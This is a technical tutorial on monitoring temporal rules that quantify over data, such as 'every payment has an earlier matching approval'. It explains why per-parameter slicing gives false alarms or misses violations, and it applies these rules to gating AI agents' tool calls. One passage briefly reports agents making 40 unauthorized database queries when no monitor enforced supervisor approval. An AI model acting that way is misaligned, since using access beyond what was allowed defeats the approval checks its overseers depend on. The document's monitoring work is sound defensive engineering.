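# Temporal rules of the form "for every payment there exists an earlier approval": why per-parameter slicing fails on them, and how to monitor them

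## Events, traces and rules that quantify over data

Runtime verification checks one run of a computer system against an exact rule, either while the system runs or afterwards from its log. It covers less than a proof about all possible runs, but it gives precise information about the run that took place. Many of these rules concern order, such as the rule that a program must open a file before it reads from it. When the events carry data, such as invoice numbers and people's names, the rules start to need the phrases "for every" and "there exists". The rule "every payment has an earlier matching approval" needs both. Per-parameter slicing, the fastest checking technique, tests each combination of data values separately and requires them all to pass, so it misjudges many rules that contain a "there exists".

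Rules of this kind are long established in banking and office compliance. They now also matter for AI agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools.

### The running example

A company gives an agent access to its accounting software. Five kinds of event matter:

- approve(u, i): person u approves invoice i.
- revoke(u, i): person u withdraws that approval.
- pay(p, i): payment p settles invoice i.
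- include(b, i): the agent puts invoice i in batch b.
- paybatch(b): the agent pays every invoice in batch b with one call.

An event is one recorded action, consisting of a name and its data values. For an agent, it is usually a tool call. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a rule language for agents, records each call as the tool's name, its arguments, its result and the call's position in the run. Approvals typically come from people, so some part of the system has to write them into the same log before a monitor can check rules about them.

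Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, ran into this problem on AgentDojo, a public collection of recorded agent runs, most of them under attack. They checked five rules, each requiring an approval before some class of risky action. The rules' logic was fine, but the recordings contained no approval events, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. At least one rule fired on 29.3% of the harmless runs.

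A trace is the finite sequence of events seen so far. In the running example, each position in the trace holds exactly one event, but some tools allow a set of simultaneous events at each position. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, points out that this choice affects what a rule means, because with one event per position, observing an event rules out all others at that position. In the running example, a payment and its approval therefore never occur at the same position, so "approved by now" and "approved earlier" mean the same thing whenever the current event is a payment.

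A monitor is a program that reads a trace event by event and reports whether a rule holds. An offline monitor checks a finished log. An online monitor runs alongside the system and can act as a gate for an agent's calls. Elkoussy and Perez append the proposed call to the trace, check the extended trace, and let the call run only if it does not definitely break a rule. Both kinds of monitor use only the trace, so what the model intended when it made a payment does not affect the result.

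### Variables and bindings

The pattern pay(p, i) contains the variables p and i. Replacing them with concrete values gives an event such as pay(p1, i1), and a trace can contain only events. A binding assigns concrete values to some or all of a rule's variables. The event pay(p1, i1) matches the pattern pay(p, i) under the binding [p ↦ p1, i ↦ i1], and approve(alice, i1) matches approve(u, i) under [u ↦ alice, i ↦ i1].

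The two bindings agree on i, the only variable they share, and that agreement is what "matching" means in "matching approval". Without it, an approval of any invoice would permit payment of any other. Languages for agent rules also need a way to match events. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks an agent's tool calls against written policies, lets rule writers restrict a rule to events that share a resource. A rule about an agent's last look at an order then ignores anything the agent has looked at since, such as a different order.

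### Four temporal operators

Temporal logic expresses order with operators, each of which is true or false at a given position of the trace. Four of them are enough for the rules about approvals. In their definitions, φ and ψ stand for any statements about events.

- Always φ, written □φ: φ holds at the current position and at every later one. Example: □ ¬revoke(alice, i1), Alice never withdraws her approval of invoice i1.
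- Eventually φ, written ◇φ: φ holds now or at some later position. Example: ◇ pay(p1, i1), payment p1 settles invoice i1 sooner or later.
- Once in the past φ, written ◆φ: φ holds now or held at some earlier position. Example: ◆ approve(alice, i1), Alice has approved invoice i1.
- φ since ψ, written φ S ψ: ψ held at some position up to now, and φ has held at every position after that one. Example: ¬revoke(alice, i1) S approve(alice, i1), Alice has approved invoice i1 and has not withdrawn the approval.

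The two past operators are defined as in *Reelay*, a recent monitoring library (Ulus, 2026). "Once" is a special case of "since", because ◆φ is equivalent to "true since φ". Reelay supports only past operators because the whole past is already in the trace at any position, so the monitor can answer immediately.

"Always" and "eventually" are harder, because a trace stops while the system may continue. Bartocci and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. One treats the trace as complete, so □φ is true if φ has held throughout, and ◇φ is false if φ has not yet held. The other considers every possible continuation and adds a third verdict, "unknown", for when some continuations satisfy the rule and others violate it. Under the second approach, a monitor can refute □ ¬revoke(alice, i1) once Alice's revocation appears in the trace, but it can never confirm the formula.

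### The central rule

In words: whenever a payment settles an invoice, somebody must have approved that invoice earlier. As a formula:

□ ∀p ∀i ( pay(p, i) → ∃u ◆ approve(u, i) )

The symbol ∀ stands for "for every", ∃ for "there exists", and the arrow for "implies". At a position where the event is not a payment, the left side of the arrow is false and the rule holds trivially. At a position with pay(p1, i1), the event fixes p and i, and the rule holds exactly when approve(u, i1) appears earlier in the trace for some person u. Only people who appear in the trace's approve events can make approve(u, i1) true, so the size of the population that u ranges over doesn't matter.

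The closest published relative of the payment rule is in *Policy Monitoring in First-Order Temporal Logic* (Basin, Klaedtke and Müller, 2010), which formalises a set of compliance rules. One of its banking rules, inspired by anti-money-laundering law, requires every transaction above a threshold to be authorised by some employee between 2 and 20 days before it goes through. The formula expresses this time limit as a window on the "once" operator. Another rule allows an accountant to publish a business report only if her manager approved it within the preceding 10 days. The condition "is her manager" stands inside the "once", next to the approval, so it must hold on the day of the approval but may have lapsed by the day of publication. The condition "is an accountant" stands outside and must hold at publication. Anyone who writes a rule about approvals must also decide when the approver needs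 to have authority, because the English sentence usually leaves this open.

Such rules arise for agents because tool calls carry structured arguments and return values. For this reason, the policy language of *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, can bind a value at one step and compare it with values at later steps. Whether a call is permitted also often depends on an earlier event that the call does not name. In an example from Kekatos and colleagues, a deletion may be dangerous "because no one approved it", but the deletion call itself looks the same whether or not someone approved it.

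### Witnesses

A witness is a value or event that makes a "there exists" statement true. For the payment pay(p1, i1), the witness is the person who approved i1, or the approve event itself. In the six-event trace below, the third column gives the central rule's verdict at each payment, and the last column gives the verdict of a stricter rule under which the approval must still be in effect.

| Position | Event | Someone approved the invoice earlier | Someone approved it and has not revoked |
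|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve(alice, i1) | | |
| 2 | approve(bob, i2) | | |
| 3 | pay(p1, i1) | yes, witness alice | yes, witness alice |
| 4 | revoke(bob, i2) | | |
| 5 | pay(p2, i2) | yes, witness bob | no |
| 6 | pay(p3, i3) | no | no |

The central rule accepts the payment at position 5 although Bob had changed his mind, because "once" never forgets. The stricter rule replaces "once" with "since":

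□ ∀p ∀i ( pay(p, i) → ∃u ( ¬revoke(u, i) S approve(u, i) ) )

Basin and colleagues use the same pattern for any state that begins with one event and ends with another, such as holding a job. The pattern takes little computation to evaluate. "Bob's approval of i2 stands" is true now if Bob approves i2 now, or if it was true at the previous position and the current event is not his revocation. A monitor can therefore store the latest answer for each pair of person and invoice instead of rereading the history.

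The stricter rule requires the same u in the approval and the revocation. Suppose Carol had also approved i2 before position 5. Bob's revocation would cancel only his own approval, Carol would serve as the witness, and the payment would pass. If the log recorded "i2 approved" and "i2 revoked" without names, it would be impossible to distinguish the two situations.

The payment at position 6 breaks the rule because no person u approved i3. A monitor can report at most the pair p3 and i3, since no particular value of u causes the violation. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017), a guide to a widely used monitor for rules with data, illustrates this with a rule that a manager must approve each published report within six days. The unapproved report is enough to identify the violation, and no particular manager is responsible for it.

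### Quantifier alternation

Quantifier alternation is a change between "for every" and "there exists" in a rule's nested quantifiers. The central rule has one such change, from ∀p ∀i to ∃u. A rule that no two different payments may settle the same invoice has none:

□ ∀p ∀q ∀i ( pay(q, i) ∧ ◆ pay(p, i) → p = q )

Where an alternation occurs, the order of the quantifiers matters. Moving ∃u to the front of the central rule gives

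∃u □ ∀p ∀i ( pay(p, i) → ◆ approve(u, i) )

which requires a single person to have approved every invoice that the agent ever pays. The first five events of the trace above satisfy the central rule and break this one, since Alice approved only i1 and Bob only i2. A quantifier in front of the whole temporal rule (a prefix quantifier) fixes its value for the entire trace, whereas a quantifier inside "always" (an embedded quantifier) may take a new value at each payment.

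It can be hard to tell from a rule's English wording how many quantifier alternations it has. "If anyone has revoked an approval of an invoice, the agent must not pay it" has none, although it sounds as though it contains a "there exists" and can be written with ¬∃u ◆ revoke(u, i) on the right of the arrow. All its quantifiers are universal, since "there is no u who revoked" means the same as "for every u, u did not revoke". Negation turns each quantifier into the other, and so does being on the left of an implication. It is therefore safest to push every negation inward until it applies directly to a statement without quantifiers, and only then count the alternations.

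Batches bring in longer patterns. When the agent calls paybatch(b), the call does not even mention the invoices. A natural rule is that each invoice in the batch has an approver:

□ ∀b ( paybatch(b) → ∀i ( ◆ include(b, i) → ∃u ◆ approve(u, i) ) )

There is still one alternation, and different invoices may have different approvers. A stricter company might want one person to take responsibility for the batch as a whole:

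□ ∀b ( paybatch(b) → ∃u ∀i ( ◆ include(b, i) → ◆ approve(u, i) ) )

The quantifiers are now "for every batch, there exists a person, for every invoice", with two alternations. *Quantified Event Automata* (Barringer, Falcone and colleagues) gives an election rule with the same quantifier pattern: for every voter, there must exist a party such that the voter belongs to it and ranks every one of its candidates.

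All of these quantifiers range over data values inside one trace. The rules therefore differ from hyperproperties, which apply to sets of traces and can require, for example, that two runs with the same public inputs produce the same public outputs.

When Basin and colleagues published their banking rules in 2010, they listed several existing monitors that supported only one of the two quantifiers, supported both only in restricted ways, or did not allow them to alternate arbitrarily. Barringer and colleagues attribute slicing's limitation to its theory, which implicitly puts "for every" in front of each parameter and so does not allow ∃u.

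## How per-parameter slicing works and why an existential breaks it

Per-parameter slicing replaces one check on data-carrying events with many checks on plain event names. Users write a rule as if there were only one file or invoice. The monitor then sorts the trace into one slice per parameter binding, removes the data values and runs an ordinary automaton over each slice. *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (Roşu and Chen, 2012) defines the technique mathematically and proves its algorithms correct.

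### Which events enter a slice

Every event has a binding of its own. The event approve(ann, i1) has the binding [u ↦ ann, i ↦ i1], and an event without data has the empty binding. An event enters the slice of a binding θ exactly when θ contains the event's own binding, that is, when θ gives the same value to every variable that the event binds. Write τ for a trace, e⟨θ′⟩ for an event with name e and binding θ′, and τ↾θ for the slice of τ that belongs to θ. The slice of the empty trace is empty, and each further event extends it as follows:

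- (τ e⟨θ′⟩)↾θ = (τ↾θ) e, if θ contains θ′
- (τ e⟨θ′⟩)↾θ = τ↾θ, otherwise

Only the name e goes into the slice, so an automaton that knows nothing about data can read it.

Because an event's binding must be contained in θ, the slice for θ can include events that bind fewer variables than θ but not events that bind more. Roşu and Chen illustrate this with a procedure that acquires and releases resources. The events that mark the procedure's beginning and end have no data, so they enter the slice of every resource. The event acquire(r1) enters the slice of r1 but not the slice of the empty binding, because there it would be mixed with acquisitions and releases of other resources.

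Barringer and colleagues use a smaller example, the rule that open and close events for each file must alternate. For a single file, this is the regular expression (open close)\*. In the trace open(1), close(2), close(1), the slice for file 1 is "open, close", which fits the expression. The slice for file 2 is "close", which does not fit, so the monitor reports file 2.

### One automaton state for each binding

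A monitor can store one automaton state per binding instead of the whole slice, because an automaton's future behaviour depends only on its current state. The automaton for the file rule has three states: closed (where it starts), open and error.

| Event | State for file 1 | State for file 2 |
|---|---|---|
| open(1) | open | no entry yet |
| close(2) | open | error |
| close(1) | closed | error |

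With one variable this is simple bookkeeping. It gets harder when a rule has several variables and each event binds only some of them, because the monitor must then assemble complete bindings from parts. Roşu and Chen's basic algorithm keeps a table of bindings and states, which at first contains only the empty binding in the automaton's initial state. When an event e with binding θ arrives, the monitor goes through four steps:

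1. It combines θ with every binding in the table that agrees with it on all shared variables. The empty binding agrees with everything, so θ itself is always one of the results.
2. For each result, it looks up the largest binding in the table that the result contains, and takes that binding's state.
3. It advances this state by e and stores the new state under the result.
4. If the new state is a failure, it reports the failure together with the binding.

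Step 2 gives a new binding the right history because, until then, its slice was identical to the slice of the largest recorded binding it contains.

One of their examples is the rule that a Java program must not modify a vector while stepping through it with an iterator. In the trace create(v1, i1), next(i1), create(v1, i2), update(v1), next(i1), a program creates two iterators over one vector, modifies the vector, and then uses the older iterator again. The update binds only the vector, so it advances the states of both (v1, i1) and (v1, i2). The last event completes the forbidden pattern only for (v1, i1), so the monitor reports that pair. This is correct, because one violating pair is a bug even if every other pair follows the rule. For this rule, requiring every slice to pass is what its author wants.

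### Why it is fast

Taken literally, step 1 would search the whole table at every event. JavaMOP, a tool that compiles such rules into monitoring code for Java programs, instead uses the values in the event to look states up directly. *RV-Monitor*, by Luo, Zhang and colleagues, describes JavaMOP's data structure, the indexing tree, a map with one level per variable. For a rule about a map m, a collection c and an iterator i, the tool follows m1, then c1, then i1 to reach the state it needs. An event that binds only c and i can't use this tree, so JavaMOP keeps another one for that combination, with sets of states at its leaves. A small cache holds the most recently used states, since programs tend to use the same object several times in a row.

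Roşu and Chen measured the effect on a standard collection of Java programs. The hardest case was bloat, which creates more than 940,000 iterators in one run. Under a rule much like the one about vectors, JavaMOP slowed bloat down by 569%, and a commercial successor of JavaMOP slowed it down by 251%. Tracematches, an older tool that uses one monitor for the whole rule instead of one per binding, slowed it down by 19,194%. JavaMOP was faster than Tracematches but used more memory, with a peak of 147 MB against 7.7 MB for Tracematches and 4.9 MB for the program alone. On most of the other programs, JavaMOP's slowdown stayed below 80%.

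Memory use remains the main weakness. Jin, Meredith and colleagues note that the number of separate monitor states is unbounded in theory and tends to be enormous in practice. Luo and colleagues identify the indexing trees as the main remaining source of overhead when many rules run together. Their system lets the trees share references to the same object, and it monitored 179 rules about the Java libraries simultaneously.

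Some of this growth is unavoidable. Roşu and Chen show why with the rule that a server must authenticate every key before using it:

□ ( use → ◆ authenticate ), sliced by the key k

Any monitor for this rule has to store every authenticated key, because otherwise it can't check whether a later use is legitimate. Slicing still gives the right verdicts. For example, if a trace shows k2 being used, then authenticated, then used again, the slice for k2 is "use, authenticate, use", and the monitor reports k2 at its first use.

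### The three-event false alarm

The central payment rule looks almost the same. Replace "use" by "pay" and "authenticate" by "approve", and the part without data becomes

□ ( pay → ◆ approve )

The difference is that an approval names a person as well as an invoice. Suppose the rule's author turns all three variables, p, i and u, into slicing variables, and the company's log contains these events:

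1. approve(ann, i1)
2. pay(p1, i1)
3. approve(bob, i1)

The trace complies with the rule, since Ann approved the invoice before the payment. Bob's later approval is redundant and harmless. Slicing nevertheless rejects the trace. The algorithm creates the following bindings, here with their slices at the end of the trace:

| Binding | Slice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| empty | no events | passes |
| u = ann, i = i1 | approve | passes |
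| p = p1, i = i1 | pay | fails |
| p = p1, i = i1, u = ann | approve, pay | passes |
| u = bob, i = i1 | approve | passes |
| p = p1, i = i1, u = bob | pay, approve | fails |

The last row is the most important false alarm here. Ann's approval binds u to ann, so it can't be in a slice where u is bob. That leaves a payment followed by an approval, which the automaton correctly rejects.

The binding of p1 and i1 alone also fails. It leaves u open, so neither approval can enter its slice, which contains only the payment. Roşu and Chen's definition gives every binding, partial or complete, a verdict by applying the rule to its slice. Their algorithm therefore reports a failure for p1 and i1 at the second event, before Bob's approval. When that approval arrives, the complete binding with Bob starts in the failed state of the partial binding.

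Under the plain definition, every payment sets off an alarm, because each one produces a partial binding whose slice contains only a single "pay", whether or not somebody approved the invoice. The alarms therefore can't be used to tell unapproved payments from approved ones.

### Restricting reports to complete bindings

JavaMOP has two keywords that rule writers can put in front of a rule to deal with alarms from partial bindings (Meredith, Jin and colleagues, 2011, *An Overview of the MOP Runtime Verification Framework*). With "full-binding", a monitor state raises a failure only once every variable has a value. With "connected", the objects in the binding must also be linked by an event that occurred.

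Their example again forbids using an object after a change to the underlying vector, this time an enumeration, an older Java relative of the iterator. The automaton's first event must be the creation of the enumeration, which binds both the vector and the enumeration. A binding that contains only the enumeration therefore has a slice with uses but no creation, and it fails at the first use. The "full-binding" keyword suppresses this false alarm. A complete binding can also cause a false alarm if it pairs an enumeration with an unrelated vector that the program modified, and the "connected" keyword suppresses that.

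For enumerations the restriction loses nothing, because an enumeration always comes from some vector, and the creation event supplies the complete binding. Payments lack this guarantee. An approver is exactly what is missing when a payment breaks the rule, and without an approver there is no complete binding to report. The consequences follow from the definitions:

| Trace | Complies with the rule? | All bindings reported | Only complete bindings reported |
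|---|---|---|---|
| approve(ann, i1), pay(p1, i1) | yes | alarm | no alarm |
| approve(ann, i1), pay(p1, i1), approve(bob, i1) | yes | alarm | alarm |
| pay(p3, i3) | no | alarm | no alarm |

"Full-binding" fixes the ordinary case in the top row, but it still raises the false alarm about Bob. Worse, it now misses a payment that nobody approved. In effect, the tool instead requires everyone who ever approves an invoice to do so before each payment of it. An invoice with no approvers trivially meets that requirement.

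Adding "connected" doesn't help. The events link Bob to i1 and i1 to p1, so if such a chain counts as a connection, Bob's false alarm stays. If a single event has to carry all three values, no event in the payment rule qualifies, and the monitor never reports anything.

According to Roşu and Chen, earlier versions of JavaMOP could handle only traces in which the first event of each slice gave a value to every variable. Neither an approval nor a payment does that here, so those versions could not have handled this example.

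### Three limits of classical slicing

The false alarm comes from requiring every binding to pass. Accounts differ on where that requirement originates. Roşu and Chen warn against confusing their parameters with universally quantified variables. In their theory, a rule with parameters yields a table of independent verdicts, one per binding. They point out that a rule's author may equally well describe bad behaviour as good, in which case a match indicates an error in the program. Barringer and colleagues, by contrast, find an implicit "for every" in the theory itself.

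Both descriptions fit the technique, at different stages. The table of verdicts has no quantifier. A universal quantifier enters when a tool reports each failing row by itself, because a trace then produces no report only if no row fails. For the payment rule, a tool would have to check whether at least one approver passes among all the rows with the same p and i, which JavaMOP's reporting does not do.

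Barringer and colleagues name two further limits, and these can defeat slicing even when every quantifier in a rule is universal.

One is that each event name can have only a single list of variables, because the monitor must turn each observed event into exactly one binding to update its table. Their example is a rule that while one philosopher in a group is talking, nobody else may start. The rule needs both start(x) and start(y), so an observed start(1) could give a value to either x or y. The ban on paying an invoice twice has the same problem because it compares pay(p, i) with pay(q, i), and an observed payment could supply a value for p or for q. Classical slicing can't express that rule, even though it contains no "there exists".

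The other limit is that every variable takes part in slicing, so its value stays fixed within a slice. Barringer and colleagues illustrate this with an auction in which the bids on an item must keep rising. If the bids on a hat are 1, then 10, then 5, and the amount is a slicing variable, each bid ends up in its own slice and the monitor misses the drop from 10 to 5. Checking the rule requires keeping the item fixed while the amount changes from event to event. Quantified event automata, the formalism Barringer and colleagues propose instead, remove all three limits.

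Roşu and Chen also restrict parameters to the front of a rule, so a rule can't bind a parameter to a new value at each payment. They accepted this because they wanted the method to work with any rule language, including regular expressions and grammars, and a parameter declared inside the rule would have to be part of one language's syntax. They observe that nested parameters are also harder to understand and make monitoring slower.

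### Which formulas survive slicing

If reporting causes the false alarm, splitting the trace may itself be sound. In *From First-Order Temporal Logic to Parametric Trace Slicing* (2015), Reger and Rydeheard examine which temporal logic formulas have the same truth value on a slice as on the whole trace.

Suppose a rule has all its quantifiers at the front, followed by a quantifier-free temporal formula φ. A binding assigns a value to every variable. An event is relevant to a binding if it matches one of the event patterns in φ after the binding's values are filled in. For φ = □ ( pay(p, i) → ◆ approve(u, i) ) and the binding [p ↦ p1, i ↦ i1, u ↦ bob], the relevant events are pay(p1, i1) and approve(bob, i1). The formula φ is sliceable if, for every trace and binding, it has the same truth value on the full trace as on the sequence of relevant events alone.

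The proof that a formula is sliceable requires that adding or deleting an irrelevant event never change the formula's truth value. Deleting all the irrelevant events from a trace, one at a time, leaves exactly the slice. If no deletion changes the truth value, the formula has the same truth value on the trace and the slice.

No pattern in φ matches an irrelevant event, so each pattern is false there and each negated pattern is true. An implication such as "if this is the payment, then ..." therefore holds automatically. Three kinds of formula still cause problems, and the sliceable fragment has to restrict them.

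**"Next".** The formula ○φ is true if φ holds at the very next position. Consider a rule that payment must follow approval immediately:

□ ( approve(u, i) → ○ pay(p, i) )

The trace approve(ann, i1), pay(p1, i1) satisfies a rule that the payment must come immediately after the approval. If Bob approves some other invoice between the two events, the full trace breaks the rule, but the slice for Ann, i1 and p1 is unchanged and still passes. Slicing can't preserve adjacency, because removing the events between two others makes those two adjacent.

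Slicing can make events adjacent that were not adjacent in the full trace, and sometimes the rule's author intends this. Roşu and Chen give a rule that each call for an iterator's next element must come directly after a check that there is one. They write it with the operator "previous" and slice by iterator. Within a slice, "previous" refers to the previous event of the same iterator, so a program may use a second iterator between the check and the call, which would break the rule on the full trace. A formula that is not sliceable can therefore still be a sensible rule for a slicing tool, provided its author means the sliced version.

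A formula without a temporal operator describes only the first event, so approve(u, i) alone requires the trace to begin with that approval. Suppose the agent puts invoice i1 into a batch and Ann then approves it. For Ann and i1, the formula is false on the full trace, which begins with include(b1, i1), but true on the slice, which begins with the approval. A negated pattern such as ¬pay(p, i) has the opposite problem. It is true of a trace that begins with an unrelated event, but may become false once slicing removes that event. An event pattern is safe to slice only inside an operator that can skip irrelevant events, as "always" does in the payment rule.

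The formula φ U ψ is true if ψ holds now or at some later position and φ holds at every position before that. An irrelevant event can interfere with either φ or ψ.

The left side of U must be true at irrelevant events. The formula approve(u, i) U pay(p, i) violates this requirement because it allows only Ann's approvals of i1 before payment p1. If the agent puts another invoice into a batch during that time, the formula is false on the full trace but true on the slice. The formula ¬pay(p, i) U approve(u, i), "no payment until the approval", meets the requirement because an unrelated event is never the payment in question.

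The right side of U must instead be false at irrelevant events, so that none of them can make the formula true. The formula true U ¬approve(u, i) violates this requirement, since it is true if something other than this approval eventually happens. In the trace approve(ann, i1), include(b1, i7), the second event makes it true. The slice for Ann and i1 contains only the approval, so the formula is false there.

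The same conditions apply to the past operator "since". In ¬revoke(u, i) S approve(u, i), the condition for a standing approval, the left side is true and the right side is false at every unrelated event. Slicing therefore preserves this condition inside an "always" that tests it only at payments.

### The splitting is sound, the combining is not

The temporal part of the central rule passes all of these tests. It has no "next", its patterns are inside "always", and an irrelevant event neither violates the implication nor counts as an approval. For each choice of p, i and u, checking the slice gives the same result as checking the full trace.

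In Bob's slice, where u is fixed to Bob, the formula requires Bob himself to have approved i1 before payment p1. He had not, so "fails" is the correct verdict for that row, just as "passes" is correct for Ann. The tool goes wrong when it then treats Bob's "fails" as a violation by the whole trace.

Reger and Rydeheard's fragment accordingly allows existential quantifiers in the prefix as well as universal ones. A monitor can split the trace as before and then combine the verdicts as the quantifiers prescribe:

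∀p ∀i ∃u □ ( pay(p, i) → ◆ approve(u, i) )

For p1 and i1, the candidates are Ann, who passes, and Bob, who fails. One passing candidate is enough, so the trace complies. For the unapproved payment p3, no candidate approved i3, so the monitor reports a violation. Projecting a trace onto slices therefore doesn't require the universal reading used in JavaMOP and similar tools, which is a choice about how to combine verdicts.

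Combining the verdicts differently requires changes to the monitor. It can no longer raise an alarm as soon as one row fails, but must first group the rows by payment and invoice. It must also track payments that have no complete binding, since a missing row may itself be a violation. The fragment covers only prefix quantifiers, because a table with one fixed value of u per row can't directly represent an embedded quantifier.

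## Which agent authorization rules need an existential quantifier

The payment rule causes false alarms under slicing because of one variable, the approver u, which appears in the approval but not in the payment. The payment therefore doesn't identify the approver. Other rules with such a variable have the same problem, and a rule's author can find these variables before writing any formula.

### A test for any rule

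The author first identifies the triggering call, which is the call that the rule permits or blocks, and lists its variables. The author then lists the earlier events that the rule requires and picks out the variables that occur only there. In the payment rule, the call has p and i, the required approval has u and i, and u is the only extra variable. Three questions about each extra variable show what kind of rule it is:

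1. Does the call determine its value?
2. Must more than one event share it?
3. Does a "for every" follow it?

A rule needs no existential quantifier for a value that the call determines, even if the call does not contain that value. For example, a refund call may carry only an order number, but if every order has exactly one owner, the number determines the owner. "There exists an owner" and "for every owner" then mean the same thing. The monitor still needs the record that links orders to owners, either in the trace or in a database it can query.

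Two events can share a variable even when the rule forbids one of them. For example, if the approver must not have revoked the approval, the approval and the forbidden revocation share u because they concern the same person. A variable that occurs only in forbidden events is never on the list, because "nobody has revoked" is a universal statement.

The test applies only to data values, not to moments in time. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a "before" operator that requires, for every call of one tool, some earlier call of another. This definition always contains a "there exists" over positions in the trace, which the operator ◆ already handles. In the paper's example, an agent may read a file only after opening the same file. The read call determines the file name, so the rule has no existential quantifier over data. The travel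 rule used as the running example in *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) has none either. It allows an agent to book a train or flight from x to y only after checking the distance from x to y. The booking contains both places, and a check of Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal.

The answers sort rules into five classes:

| Extra variables | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|
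| None, or the call determines them all | Universal only | Nobody approves an invoice they requested |
| One, occurring in one event | Single-event witness | Somebody approved the invoice |
| One, occurring in several events | Shared witness | The approver had authority and has not revoked |
| Two that must differ | Two distinct witnesses | Two different people approved the invoice |
| One, followed by a "for every" | Covering witness | One person approved every invoice in the batch |

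A rule can belong to more than one class. For example, a company might require two different approvers who both held authority at the time. The two witnesses must then be distinct, and each must also be a shared witness.

### Separation of duty as a ban

Separation of duty means that different people must carry out different steps of a sensitive task. *Relationships, Paths and Principal Matching* (2015), which proposes an access control model, gives the example that whoever may add new suppliers should not also approve payments to suppliers. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, traces the idea to accounting and notes that NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, lists it as AC-5.

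Let request(u, i) mean that person u asks the company to pay invoice i. The simplest separation rule for invoices is

□ ∀u ∀i ( approve(u, i) → ¬◆ request(u, i) )

The triggering call is the approval, which contains both variables, u and i. The rule forbids an earlier request by the same user for the same i, so it adds no variables and needs only universal quantifiers. Slicing handles it correctly because every request and approval gives values to both variables, so no partial bindings arise. If the slice for Ann and i1 fails, Ann did approve her own request.

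Several agent systems have rules of this form. *ContextNest* (2026), a system that controls which documents AI agents may use, prevents anyone from publishing a version that they wrote, and even a reviewer cannot approve their own text. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents, lets an agent grant permissions to the agents it creates but never to itself. *L3M* also supports an arrangement in which no party both writes a program and runs it:

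□ ∀x ∀d ( run(x, d) → ¬◆ write(x, d) )

Here x is a party and d identifies the exact bytes of the program.

A ban of this kind does not guarantee that anybody checks anything. If Ann requests an invoice and the agent pays it without any approval, nobody has approved their own request and the ban holds. GitHub, the software platform, uses a requirement instead. Its coding agent Copilot proposes changes to a program as pull requests. Where a repository requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for a pull request may approve it, but GitHub does not count that approval, and somebody else must approve before the change can go in. With c for the change and merge(c) for adding it to the program, the rule is

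□ ∀c ( merge(c) → ∃v ( ◆ approve(v, c) ∧ ¬◆ request(v, c) ) )

The call merge(c) does not contain the reviewer v, and v occurs in both the approval and the forbidden request. This makes v a shared witness. The two ways of separating duties give different verdicts, and neither implies the other:

| Events before merge(c1) | Nobody approves their own request | Somebody else has approved |
|---|---|---|
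| request(ann, c1) | holds | fails |
| request(ann, c1), approve(bob, c1) | holds | holds |
| request(ann, c1), approve(ann, c1), approve(bob, c1) | fails | holds |

The ban is enough for *ContextNest* because publishing a version also approves it. A version cannot reach the agents until someone other than its author publishes it. When approval and the action that needs it are separate events, as with invoices and payments, a company that wants an independent check needs the existential form.

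### One witness in one event

The central payment rule is the standard case of a single-event witness, because any approver will do and nothing else in the rule depends on who it was. Many human approval gates for agents work like this. When Copilot opens a pull request or pushes changes, GitHub waits for a human to press an approval button before running the repository's automated jobs, since those jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets. Administrators have been able to turn this requirement off since March 2026 (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

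The witness need not be a person. *Maris* (2025), which enforces privacy policies in multi-agent systems, has a rule that an agent may send outreach messages to patients only if a database query ran in the last 3,600 seconds. In *MENTOR*, an agent may book business class only if it has established an urgent reason and found no economy seat on the route. The booking call contains the route but not the reason, so the reason is a witness.

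What the call determines can include who is calling. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested a rule on a system of agents that look up drug labels in a database of the US Food and Drug Administration. An agent may query the database only after a supervisor has approved it, and the approval must belong to the same instance of the agent, so it does not carry over from an earlier session. With s for the agent instance and a for the approval event, the central part of the rule is

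□ ∀s ( query(s) → ∃a ◆ approval(a, s) )

The query determines s, and only a is existentially quantified. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 trials. With enforcement, they made none and still reached the correct answer in all 15 trials.

If a rule's author forgets to match a variable, the rule becomes too weak. Another rule from Palumbo and colleagues stops an agent from releasing project data to an outside client unless a vice-president has approved. Its condition holds if any such approval occurs in the history the release depends on. The condition has no variable for the project or the data, so an approval given for one release can also permit a later one. The test reveals this because the call and the required event share no variable.

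An approval can lapse and still leave the rule in this class. GitHub lets Copilot itself approve pull requests if a repository enables this, and it withdraws that approval when somebody adds new commits, as GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes. As a condition on merging change c:

∃v ( ¬push(c) S approve(v, c) )

The event push(c), which adds commits, does not contain v, so the quantifier can move inward to give ¬push(c) S ∃v approve(v, c) without changing the meaning. A monitor then only has to remember, for each change, whether a valid approval exists. The quantifier can't be moved this way for revoke(u, i), because that event contains the approver.

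### A witness that several events share

Suppose a payment needs an approver who held authority when approving and has not revoked since. Let appoint(u) give person u the authority to approve invoices and dismiss(u) take it away. The rule is

□ ∀p ∀i ( pay(p, i) → ∃u ( ¬revoke(u, i) S ( approve(u, i) ∧ ( ¬dismiss(u) S appoint(u) ) ) ) )

The innermost part, ¬dismiss(u) S appoint(u), must hold at the time of approval, so a later dismissal does not undo the approval, although a later revocation does. The variable u occurs in four kinds of event and must refer to the same person in all of them.

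It is easy to lose this connection by checking the conditions separately. Take a short trace:

1. appoint(ann)
2. approve(bob, i1)
3. pay(p1, i1)

Suppose Ann had authority, but invoice i1 was approved by Bob, who had none. A monitor that checks "somebody had authority" and "somebody approved i1" as two separate conditions accepts the payment, although no authorized person approved the invoice. If A(u) means that u had authority and B(u) means that u approved i1, then ∃u ( A(u) ∧ B(u) ) is stronger than ∃u A(u) ∧ ∃u B(u) because it requires the same person to satisfy both conditions.

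Delegation produces chains of shared witnesses. If the appointed budget owner w may delegate to a deputy u, a payment approved by a deputy has to satisfy

∃u ∃w ◆ ( approve(u, i) ∧ ◆ ( delegate(w, u) ∧ ◆ appoint(w) ) )

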